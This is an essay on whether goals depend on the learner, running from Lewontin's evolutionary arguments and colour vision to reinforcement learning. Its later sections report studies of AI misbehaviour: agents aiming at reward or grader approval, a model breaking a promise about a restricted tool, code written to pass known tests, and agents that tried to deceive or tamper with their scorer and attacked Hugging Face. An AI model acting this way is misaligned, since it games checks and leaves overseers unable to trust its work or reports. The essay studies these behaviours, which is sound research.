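His main example is the evolution of sea lions from a land-living carnivore. Let O measure how well the animal's limbs suit swimming and E how much of its living it makes in the water, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that O starts at 0 and in each period moves halfway towards E. If E stays at 0.2, O rises to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and approaches 0.2 without passing it, so the environment has set the target in advance. Now suppose that E starts at 0.2 but grows in each period by half the current value of O, because an animal that swims better spends more time at sea. O then rises to 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.26, by which time E has reached 0.425. Someone who measured the environment only at the start would have wrongly predicted that O would never pass 0.2.

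### What remains fixed when the problem moves

Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, defend the traditional view but not the equation dE/dt = g(E). They doubt that evolutionary biologists ever believed it, and point out that Darwin wrote a book about earthworms living in soil that earthworms had made. They also agree with Lewontin that ecological problems change as a species changes.

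They disagree about what follows. Evolution produces complex organs because small improvements accumulate, which can happen only if something counts as better throughout. Fromhage and Houston argue that this requires a criterion of good design that stays the same while particular problems come and go. For instance, a predator can keep benefiting from sharp eyes and fast reflexes even as the climate changes.

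Selection depends not only on the number of offspring but also on how much each is expected to contribute to the future gene pool, which biologists call its reproductive value. Suppose a parent can have either one typical offspring or three small ones. If a typical offspring has a reproductive value of 1 and each small one 0.4, the three small ones total 1.2 and selection favours them. If each small one has a value of 0.3, they total 0.9 and selection favours the single offspring. In a growing population, early offspring also count for more, because an individual born into a population of 100 makes up a larger share of it than one born into a population of 200.

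Fromhage and Houston therefore weight each offspring by its reproductive value. Their general criterion is inclusive fitness, which, roughly, also counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives. They acknowledge that some genes spread at the organism's expense, and that selection does not always favour better designs in the short term. They expect these exceptions to play only a minor role over the long periods in which complex organs evolve.

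Lewontin describes a case in which he sees no way to say whether a population has become better adapted, but Fromhage and Houston's criterion gives a definite answer. He imagines a population of 100 insects with a limited food supply. One mutation doubles the number of eggs and spreads, but the number of adults stays at 100 because the extra young die. Another mutation halves the food each insect needs, and the population grows to 200. By Fromhage and Houston's criterion, both mutations are improvements because, while each was spreading, its bearers left more descendants than their rivals. They regard the size and survival of the population as irrelevant.

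They accept part of Lewontin's position, as their beaver example shows. By "environment" they mean everything that determines how a trait affects fitness, including the species' own current traits. A beaver's flat tail and webbed feet help make dam-building worthwhile, so they are part of the environment in which dam-building evolves. If people filled the landscape with ready-made dams, building more would waste effort, and selection would disfavor it. Inclusive fitness therefore provides a single formula, but its value for a given trait depends on what the organism is already like. The formula can be used to compare a beaver that builds dams with one that doesn't, but it doesn't show that dam-building was a problem before there were beavers, so Lewontin's argument stands on that narrower point.

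### Does colour vision have a task?

Most of Lewontin's examples concern bodies and habits, while the question about trained agents concerns internal representations. The same dispute has taken place over perception. The vision scientist David Marr held that research on vision should cover several levels, which Edelman, in an article in homage to him, describes as running from abstract questions of purpose and utility down to implementation. This suggests that a researcher could say what vision is for before knowing how any eye or brain does it. According to Thompson's *Colour vision, evolution, and perceptual content*, computational models of colour vision assume that its purpose is to detect surface reflectance, the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength.

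Thompson, Palacios and Varela (1992), in *Ways of coloring*, reject the idea that vision recovers features that someone can specify in advance, independently of what the animal can sense and do. In their view, vision guides activity in an environment that the activity itself largely determines. They support this by comparing species, which we would expect to differ in how well they detect the same thing if colour vision had a single task. Thompson argues that animals' colour vision differs too fundamentally for that and does not converge on any one property of the environment. Bees, for example, find food using ultraviolet light, which people cannot see.

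Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, defend the view that colours are physical properties of surfaces. Their best argument for identifying colours with reflectance is that colours look roughly constant when the light changes. A tomato does not seem to change colour when someone carries it from a sunny garden into a kitchen lit by a bulb. The light reaching the eye is quite different in the two places, but the tomato's reflectance is the same. They also warn against confusing a property with the conditions for detecting it. A thermostat detects that a room is below 65°F only if someone has set its dial correctly, but the room's temperature does not depend on the dial.

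The difficult case for them is that surfaces with very different reflectances can look exactly alike. In a simplified example, the spectrum has four bands and white light falls on two surfaces. Surface P reflects 0.6, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of the light in the four bands, and surface Q reflects 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. One animal has two kinds of receptor, one that adds up the light in bands 1 and 2 and another that adds up the light in bands 3 and 4. It receives 0.8 and 0.8 from both surfaces, so it cannot tell them apart. A second animal has one kind of receptor for bands 1 and 3 and another for bands 2 and 4. It receives 0.9 and 0.7 from P but 0.7 and 0.9 from Q, so it can tell them apart.

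Byrne and Hilbert respond that a colour is a type of reflectance, meaning a set that includes all the reflectances that look the same. They concede that these types would not interest physicists or anyone else unconcerned with human perceivers. But they argue that whether an object has a given type of reflectance is a plain fact, and that rubies would have had the type they do even if people had never evolved.

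They answer the point about environment and activity by comparing colour to shape. Primate colour vision and the colours of fruit may have evolved together, since primates eat the fruit and spread the seeds. Similarly, a car company might adjust its cupholders to fit a popular coffee cup, the coffee company might then adjust its cup, and so on. Each shape would depend on the history of the other, but shape would still be a physical property.

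This reply works as an account of what colours are, but it is weaker as an account of what colour vision is for. In the example, P and Q are physically different whichever animal is looking, but whether a sorting task should put them in the same pile depends on which animal's vision sets the standard. Byrne and Hilbert can list the reflectances in each pile without mentioning vision, but they need human vision to decide which reflectances belong there. They said in 2003 that their view of colour itself was probably a minority opinion, at least among colour scientists. Watkins and Shech (2025), who also hold that objects have their colours independently of how anyone experiences them, still call this a minority position in *The Metaphysics of Color*.

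For a designer, though, it matters a great deal whose vision determines the list. Suppose a farm wants a robot to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by the colours its customers see. The customers' vision determines which reflectances belong together. The robot's camera doesn't affect that grouping, and a camera that confuses P with Q would do the job badly. So the task depends on perceivers but is still agent-independent.

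### From natural selection to training

Lewontin himself distinguishes breeding from evolution in the wild, where nature does not determine how to divide the world into problems. In his 1983 essay, he explains that under artificial selection, the people doing the selecting define the traits. If soybean cake fetches a good price, they define "yield" as the dry weight of the beans, and if the market changes, they may redefine it as oil per hectare.

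A designer who writes a reward function makes a decision of the same kind. Many tasks are possible in the laboratory with its two shelves of bottles, such as fetching water, arranging the bottles by height or visiting the shelves in turn. Most of them remain hypothetical, like the niche of the grass-eating snake. The designer picks one before the first training step by writing the code that computes the reward. Lewontin's second premise, that the world contains too many possible problems, therefore has little force against designed tasks. The technician's tests also showed that the designer can make this choice without using the agent's variables.

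We can't infer from this what the agent will learn to aim at, just as natural selection doesn't require organisms to represent fitness. Lewontin describes an experimenter who breeds rats according to how often they bite the technician and reports a change in "aggression". But the rats may bite more only because their tails are more sensitive.

The Mars probes are more of a warning to designers. Their goal of finding life did not refer to any particular organism, but their measurements assumed organisms like those on Earth. A training reward can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the designer of the water robot puts a pressure sensor on the bench and gives a reward of 1 whenever something weighs it down, assuming it will be a bottle. The goal is independent of the agent, but this way of measuring it relies on a guess about what the agent will do, so a robot that leans its arm on the bench also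 gets the reward.

Lewontin's third premise, that organisms alter their environment, is already part of reinforcement learning. The agent's actions help determine the next environment state, which corresponds to g(O, E), not g(E). But the rule that turns states and actions into the next state and the rule that computes the reward stay fixed, and both can be written down before there is an agent.

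But the situations in which the agent earns its reward depend on its policy. If π is the policy and h a possible history, the expected return is

J(π) = Σ P(h | π, E) × G(h)

where the sum runs over all possible histories, P is the probability of each and G is its return. The reward code determines G. The policy affects P, and so it affects which parts of the reward code matter. Suppose the robot goes to shelf A on 5% of its trips. In 1,000 trips, about 50 of the technician's tests concern bottles from A, and a mistake in testing those bottles hardly affects training. If the robot later goes to A on 95% of its trips, the same mistake affects about 950 tests.

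New problems can also appear during training, much as breaking shells became a problem for thrushes. A robot that carries closed bottles cannot spill anything, but if it learns to remove the caps first, it has to keep the bottles level. A designer who included a penalty of 1 for every spill specified how bad spilling is before any robot faced the problem. Fromhage and Houston's reply fits this case well, since the standard for judging the new problem already existed. It fits less well if the designer forgot about spills and rewrote the reward after noticing the wet floor. The reward has then changed in response to the agent, and only the designer's underlying goal can have stayed the same.

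### Learning without a final solution

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* brings adaptation into reinforcement learning for a different reason. It criticises the field for treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. This suits a game such as backgammon, where an agent that has reached optimal play has nothing left to learn. The paper recommends also treating learning as adaptation, so that researchers study how agents keep improving as well as whether they solve a task. It leaves open how to evaluate agents that keep improving.

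The proposal does not require a task to depend on the agent. Suppose the two shelves swap stock every month. In the first month, shelf A is worth 0.8 and shelf B 0.6, as before. In the second, A has water in 60% of its bottles and is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, while B is worth 0.9. A robot that learns to go to A and then stops learning averages 0.65 over the two months, and one that always goes to B averages 0.75. A robot that follows the stock averages 0.85 if it notices each change at once. The reward is the same throughout, and the robot that keeps adapting does best. One could even call the rule "follow the stock" a solution, because a policy may depend on the agent's whole history.

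Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, were surprised that a paper recommending adaptation did not draw on evolutionary theory, and they supply what they think is missing. On their account, evolution improves organisms within a niche and also keeps opening up new niches, where newcomers face little competition. Some algorithms imitate this by keeping an archive of varied solutions and letting each compete only with others of its own kind. A designer of walking robots might group them by leg length and step height and keep the fastest in each group. Lewontin's second difficulty arises here as a practical problem, because the robots could be grouped in many other ways and the designer again has to choose one.

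Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution needs no objective, only a minimal criterion, which is survival to reproductive age. This is hard to reconcile with Fromhage and Houston. An animal that leaves one descendant and an animal that leaves five have both met the minimal criterion, but selection favours the second. A minimal criterion describes certain algorithms, in which every candidate that passes a threshold may reproduce, better than it describes natural selection. Something also has to set the threshold. Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light*, a write-up of a talk by Hamidi, reports that David Abel, lead author of the *Three Dogmas* paper, raised this point in the discussion.

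In the same talk, Hamidi argued that evolution violates the completeness axiom, because grass and grasshoppers live side by side and neither is better than the other. But completeness is a condition on someone's preferences, and a farmer could clearly prefer the grass even though both species survive. Their coexistence shows only that selection has not eliminated either of them.

Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that a similar process of variation and selection may occur in the brain within a single lifetime, with patterns of neural activity multiplying and competing. They acknowledge that such mechanisms are hypothetical, and the argument about tasks does not depend on them.

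### When the learner supplies its own problems

Lewontin's equations apply most directly to agents whose training problems change as they learn. The simplest case is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Suppose an agent playing rock, paper, scissors gets a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and currently plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Against a copy of this agent, paper averages a reward of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.4, so training moves the agent towards paper. Once it plays paper 60% of the time and the others 20% each, scissors averages 0.4 and paper averages 0. The reward rule is the same throughout, so the best response changes from paper to scissors only because the agent's own play has changed.

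The training reward also no longer shows whether the agent is getting better. Against an exact copy of itself, the agent averages 0 however well it plays. This resembles Van Valen's observation that species do not become safer from extinction the longer they evolve. The version that favours paper beats the version that favours rock by 0.16 per game on average, but it is no harder to exploit, since each loses 0.4 per game to an opponent who knows its habits. An agent that plays all three options equally often averages 0 against everyone. The goal that an agent should do as well as possible against the opponent that is hardest for it therefore doesn't refer to any particular learner, and it distinguishes real progress from cycling between strategies.

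In other systems the environment itself evolves. Sensorimotor AI describes POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, in which each environment has a "genome" that changes alongside the agent's. As agents solve the easier problems, the environments evolve into harder ones, so the system produces its own curriculum. According to the write-up, the resulting agents are surprisingly varied and also fitter by ordinary measures. Hamidi and Deacon argue that the idea of a search with an endpoint is of little use in settings like this, where states, actions and rewards all keep shifting.

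A learner can also write its own curriculum. Suppose a language model writes arithmetic problems and attempts each one many times, while a fixed program checks the answers. The model gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. It also gets a reward for writing each problem, equal to 1 − p, where p is the share of its attempts that succeed, or 0 if none succeed. If it solves a problem 25% of the time, the reward for writing that problem is 0.75. Once further training raises its success rate to 90%, the reward for writing the same problem falls to 0.1. The designer wrote the formula before training, but nobody could have listed the problems with the highest rewards, because they depend on what the model can do at each moment.

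This training reward depends on the agent, as Gershman's expected prediction error does, but less deeply, because an observer can compute p by counting correct answers, without looking inside the model. If two models solve a problem equally often, they get the same reward for writing it, however differently they represent numbers. As with the curiosity reward in Burda's maze, the designer's goal may not depend on the learner. If the goal is a model that is good at arithmetic, the designer can write an exam in advance to measure that.

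The goal does depend on the learner if the designer wants open-ended discovery for its own sake. The instruction "Keep solving kinds of problem that you have not solved before" sets different tasks for two models with different histories, even in the same environment. If the designer defines the kinds of problem and records which ones the model has solved, the goal depends on the model only through its history. But if the model's own features determine which problems count as the same kind, the next problem can be new for one model and not for another with an identical record.

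## Being trained on a reward and aiming at it

A designer may state the goal well and compute the training reward correctly, and still not know what the agent will aim at. Lewontin asked whether an environment poses problems before there are organisms to have them. A second argument from biology is that even if there is a criterion of success, such as leaving descendants, most organisms that meet it don't represent it in any way. If training resembles natural selection in this respect, what the agent aims at will depend partly on the variables in its internal representation.

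### Selection without a represented goal

Yudkowsky's (2007) *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that organisms carry out inherited adaptations rather than maximise fitness. Yudkowsky's example is the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago, when calories were scarce, this taste led people to the food they most needed. In rich countries today, excess calories do harm, yet ice cream still tastes good. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* adds that if taste buds did maximise fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

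Tooby and Cosmides explain this by pointing out that an individual in a new situation can be guided only by mechanisms already in its body, because natural selection doesn't act in the moment. Those mechanisms can use only signals that the body can detect. For example, the tongue can detect sweetness but not how a meal will affect the number of grandchildren the individual has.

One can also doubt that fitness was ever the target of selection. Suppose a moth breeder lets every light moth mate but only half of the dark ones. Light moths then have twice the fitness of dark moths. If the breeder favours dark moths to the same degree the next year, the two figures swap. The fitter moths spread in both years, but the breeder chose them by colour. On this view, selection favours particular traits, such as dark wings or a liking for sugar, and fitness only measures how strongly. Fromhage and Houston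 could reply that their formula for inclusive fitness stays the same while the favoured traits change. That seems right, but the formula is no use to an animal that can't evaluate it.

The analogy between evolution and training is weaker here than writers on AI often assume. The reward usually stays the same throughout training, whereas the traits that selection favours shift with climate, predators and rivals. A trained agent might therefore come much closer to maximising its reward than people have come to maximising fitness. Contraception, the usual example of how far people are from maximising fitness, is not a clear case. The desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. People also want to have and protect children, and those desires still influence what they do.

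*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and counts humans as a success for evolution. It measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. Critics in the comments reply that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not its total number of copies. Suppose half of a population of 200 carries a gene that lowers everyone's fertility, but less for carriers, who leave an average of 1.0 offspring each while the others leave 0.9. The next generation has only 190 members, yet the gene's share has risen from 50% to 52.6%. Measured by gene share, people who could have more children and choose not to are failing.

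Both measures concern how well people do by the criterion, so neither shows whether people represent it. The two sides disagree less about that question. The essay accepts that evolution did not make humans simply calculate their fitness, but adds that some people, such as the noble families who cared about their bloodlines, do consciously pursue something like it.

### What a policy-gradient update changes

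Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. It concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a world model. In the basic version, the agent first acts for an episode while the training program records each internal representation z, each action a and each reward. The program then computes the return G that followed each action. Finally, it changes every parameter θ of the policy by

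Δθ = η × G × (slope of log π(a | z) with respect to θ)

where π(a | z) is the probability that the policy gave to the action and η is a small constant, the learning rate. An action followed by a high return becomes more probable whenever z is similar.

Under the image reward, the water robot gets 0.9 for going to shelf A and 1.0 for going to shelf B. Let θ be the log-odds of going to A, starting at 0, so that the probability of A is 0.5. Here η is 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the changes easy to see. The robot first goes to A. The slope is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so θ rises by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the probability of A becomes 0.61. Next the robot goes to B. The slope is now −0.61, so θ falls by 0.61 and the probability of A drops to 0.46. Over many trips the robot comes to prefer B.

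In this calculation, the reward only determines the size of each change. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The policy never receives the reward as an input, and once training stops, the robot can keep going to B even though nothing in its z represents reward.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations running in the robot at that moment, which concern trash and cans. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. The robot doesn't meet his definition of a reward optimiser, which is an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward.

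Turner rejects the argument that training should produce agents that pursue reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. He says the same form of argument fails for evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce fitness maximisers. He adds that selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching red objects. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as the goals that are consistent with the rewards in training, and assumes that the agent learns one of them. For the water robot, this set includes clear liquid, shelf B and high reward itself.

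Turner also claims, less convincingly, that reward does not express how good an outcome is. A designer can rank policies by expected return, as Russell and Subramanian rank agents by utility, regardless of how the same rewards affect the agent during training.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates his first claim more cautiously, saying that current training methods do not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. Few people would deny this version. A comment below the essay distinguishes two meanings of "maximising reward". A robot might pursue whatever the reward function scores highly, such as pictures of clear liquid, or it might pursue the number itself and tamper with the program that computes it. An agent could pursue the pictures without ever considering the number.

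### How features decide between equally rewarded targets

If several targets earn the same reward, something other than the reward has to determine which one the agent acquires. This may be what z contains and how prominent each feature is, because the update rule can only strengthen responses to what z already contains, and it strengthens responses to prominent features most.

For example, suppose two features are present whenever an agent gets its reward, and its representation encodes the first at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.1. The log-odds of approaching are w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 0.1, and both weights start at 0. After one approach with a reward of 1, the rule raises w₁ by 0.5 and w₂ by 0.05. The first feature now contributes 0.5 to the log-odds and the second contributes 0.005, a hundredth as much. More training keeps this ratio because the features always occur together. If the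 designer then separates them, the agent will follow the first and almost ignore the second, even though both predicted reward equally well.

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022). It used CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels in which an agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places for the test, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its abilities carried over to the new levels, but it seemed to be pursuing the wrong goal.

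The agent may have learned to run right because the coin is out of view for most of a level. The updates for those steps could strengthen running right but not a response to the coin.

The agents missed the coin less often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in some of the training levels. Suppose the coin is away from the end of the level in 2% of levels, and an agent that runs to the end misses half of those coins. That agent gets the reward in 99% of levels, while an agent that seeks the coin gets it in all of them. This small difference in reward lets training favor the agent that seeks the coin, and it doesn't exist when the coin is always at the end.

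In another of their experiments, agents that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and they mostly chose the gem. The reward had not distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the way it learned. Researchers including Turner later examined a network from the same project that had learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly steer the agent by altering those channels. So some trained agents represent a target in the world, even when they pursue it only in some situations.

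Image classifiers provide more precise evidence about features, although they take no actions. Changes too small for people to see can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested whether the patterns behind such mistakes carry real information. They chose a random label for each picture in a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They then altered the pixels slightly until a trained classifier gave that label, and relabelled the picture to match. To a person, most of the resulting photographs looked mislabelled. A new classifier trained only on them still got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

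In a stricter version, each picture received the label of the next category in the list. A classifier that relied on what people see would learn to put every dog in the same wrong category. The new classifier still labeled 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, so the faint patterns must predict the true category in those photographs as well. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

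Later work limits this result. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, so some of these errors are just flaws in one classifier. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images. But this also supports the general point, since the training method and the network help determine which features count as useful. A designer and a classifier can apply the label "dog" to nearly the same photographs based on different properties.

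### Could the agent learn to pursue reward itself?

Reward is also in the training-compatible goal set, and several researchers think capable agents will tend to adopt it as a goal. In a comment on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano argues that if a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy. The two policies would receive the same reward only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which Christiano calls an extremely strong condition.

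Lukas Finnveden adds that the mismatches can be small. When people rate an agent's answers, the agent can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer will get the highest rating. Suppose raters give a correct but hesitant answer 7.0 points on average and an equally correct, confident one 7.2. An agent that chooses answers by their predicted ratings would prefer the confident one, while an agent that aims only at correctness would have no reason to.

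Steve Byrnes defends a weaker form of Turner's claim. Early in training, an agent might come to want the completed task, the reward or both, since all of these fit its first few successes. If it comes to want the task, and is by then capable enough to understand its own training, it might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. In Turner's example, an agent has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and a blueberry worth 100 is at the end of a maze. If the agent never enters the maze, no update can make it seek blueberries. The commenter jacob_cannell objects that an agent able to predict how the blueberry would change it can also predict the reward, and would go and get it if it plans by predicted reward. That objection holds for agents that plan this way, but an agent that evaluates its plans by raspberries may still stay out of the maze.

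Language models also change the argument. Turner's trash robot has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model has read a great deal about rewards, graders and tests before its reinforcement learning begins, so its internal representation can already include the grader. In a note added in 2025, Turner wrote that he had not understood this in 2022 and that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

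*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when this would happen. On each attempt at a task, the agent reasons about its reward with probability p and otherwise relies on skills specific to that task. If S is the average reward of attempts that reason about reward and L the average for the rest, the expected reward is

R = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Suppose p is 0.01, S is 0.7 and L is 0.5, and training pushes on the log-odds of p and of L in proportion to how fast each would raise R. The push on p is p(1 − p)(S − L), or about 0.002. The push on L is (1 − p) × L(1 − L), or about 0.25, which is over a hundred times as strong. In a single environment, the specific skill therefore improves quickly, and once L reaches S, reasoning about reward no longer has an advantage. Now suppose there are 200 environments, and reasoning about reward transfers fully among them while the specific skills do not transfer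 at all. The combined push on p is then about 0.4, stronger than the push on L in any one environment.

In the model's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to become dominant. *Physics of RL* does not test any of this on a real agent, and the result depends on assumptions about how well each kind of skill transfers between environments. General skills such as arithmetic also transfer, though they have nothing to do with reward. Still, the model explains why an agent trained on one platform game and a language model trained on thousands of different tasks could end up with different kinds of objective.

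Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several such targets. It describes three families of motivation that would all do about equally well in training. Fitness-seekers want to score well, or want something closely tied to scoring well. Schemers want influence for some further purpose and score well in order to get it. The third family is a mix of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. Because the three score alike, which one training produces depends on their other properties. A single simple goal might have an advantage because training strengthens it in every context, and a schemer's extra reasoning about its further purpose might gradually disappear if it makes no difference during training.

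Fitness-seekers can also differ in the kind of reward they aim for. One might aim for the total reward of the current episode, and another for the discounted return of the current action. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 now or 1.05 one step later, with a discount factor of 0.9. The first agent waits, because 1.05 is more than 1. The second takes the reward now, because the later one is worth only 0.945 after discounting. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, the two behave identically. An agent could also aim for a reward figure that does not affect training. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* considers one that aims for a high number in the log files. If it edits the files but leaves the reward used for training unchanged, training will not strengthen this behaviour.

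Redwood Research doesn't regard any of this as certain. Its later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as still somewhat incoherent. This misbehaviour includes writing code that returns the expected answers to known tests and playing down problems in finished work. It resembles fitness-seeking, but an agent could also have learned it as a set of habits.

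### Separating the grader from the task

An experimenter can tell whether an agent pursues its grader's approval or the task itself only by making the two conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a language model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition is narrower than Turner's, which requires no representation of reward.

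They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. Instead, they trained the model further on invented articles and textbooks written as though the preference were a fact. One copy of the model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. A second copy learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains why one copy would not be enough. A model that wrote more comprehensions might be trying to please the grader, but it might also have concluded that users want them, or simply have read about them a lot. The measure is therefore the difference between the two copies:

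grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (rate when the leadership wants them)

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

The next test had more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which then turned out to be necessary for finishing the task. A late stage of the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, but only 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two stages.

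To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models, each to please one particular authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed far less in a second such model, which was based on a different system.

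This is good evidence that the late o3 stages represented their grader and that this representation influenced their behavior. A fixed habit of finishing tasks or keeping promises would have produced a gap near zero. The evidence doesn't show that the model seeks approval for its own sake, since it might do so to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both cases. They also treat reward-seeking as specific to particular kinds of situation, so a model could seek reward in programming tasks but not in conversation.

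*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* includes a sceptic's view that similar behaviour in Anthropic's Opus models comes from an overpowering urge rather than a goal such as satisfying the user or impressing a judge. Someone involved in the o3 study replied by citing its results. Those results count against the sceptic's account for late o3, but the study did not include Opus, and a model could well have both urges and beliefs about graders.

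Other evidence comes from models' written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the situation a model has been given. According to OpenAI's account of the work, such reasoning increased over parts of the training of o3 and newer models. But a model can reason about its grader and then ignore it, or act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues examined two stages of o3 in tests they designed to bring out reward-seeking. The models mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

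### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents were trying to do.

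The agents had already found how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. So many of them looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and this led to the attack. METR concludes that the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

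These agents clearly represented their scorer in enough detail to plan around it, but that doesn't establish what they ultimately wanted. An agent could investigate a scorer because it wants a high score, because it wants to pass this one task by any means, or because training has strengthened a habit of persisting until something counts as success. METR's evidence also comes from agents that had joined the message board, usually because their own task was impossible, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis of over a thousand very long transcripts.

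Some of the agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task in order to gather information for the others. This fits poorly with the simplest kind of reward-seeker, which cares only about its own episode. Redwood Research expects such an agent to be selfish, and even to report another copy of itself if that brings a reward. But at least some of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they may have thought they had little to lose. The evidence against selfishness would be stronger if agents had knowingly given up a good chance of passing.

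The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check on how the flag was obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully just by submitting it. They were working towards a score based on their own model of the scorer, in which the flag alone was not enough.

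## Objectives defined in terms of a model of the world

An agent that plans with a world model can rank only the outcomes that its model describes. Its learned objective, if it has one, therefore takes variables of that model as inputs. The designer's goal likewise depends on variables in the designer's own model. An objective is representation-relative if its inputs are variables of some agent's internal representation. If Λ stands for the latent variables of a world model M, such an objective is a function u(Λ), and evaluating it requires knowing what M's variables are.

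We can state our objectives in the variables of a model and still care about the world, just as two people who agree to meet in square C4 of a map will meet at the place that square represents. A stronger claim is that our objectives are about the model itself.

The difference affects behaviour. Suppose the water robot holds a bottle from shelf B, which has a 0.6 probability of containing water, and could write a false record into its memory that a technician tested the bottle and found water. The record would raise its later estimate to nearly 1. If the robot's objective is about the liquid, the bottle is worth 0.6 with or without the record, because the robot's present model predicts that the record won't change what is in the bottle. If the objective is about the robot's later estimate, writing the record raises the value to nearly 1.

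### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values are stated in a model's variables but are about the world, and that this combination is hard to make sense of. He represents a person as an ideal Bayesian agent whose world model is a network of variables X, linked by cause and effect. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)]

where do(a) means that the agent brings the action about and does not merely observe it. Most of the variables are latent. People care about trees, cars and other people, but what reaches their eyes is light, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

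People also care about the true values of these variables. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, and may never find out. The expectation E[u] is only the person's estimate of how well things have gone.

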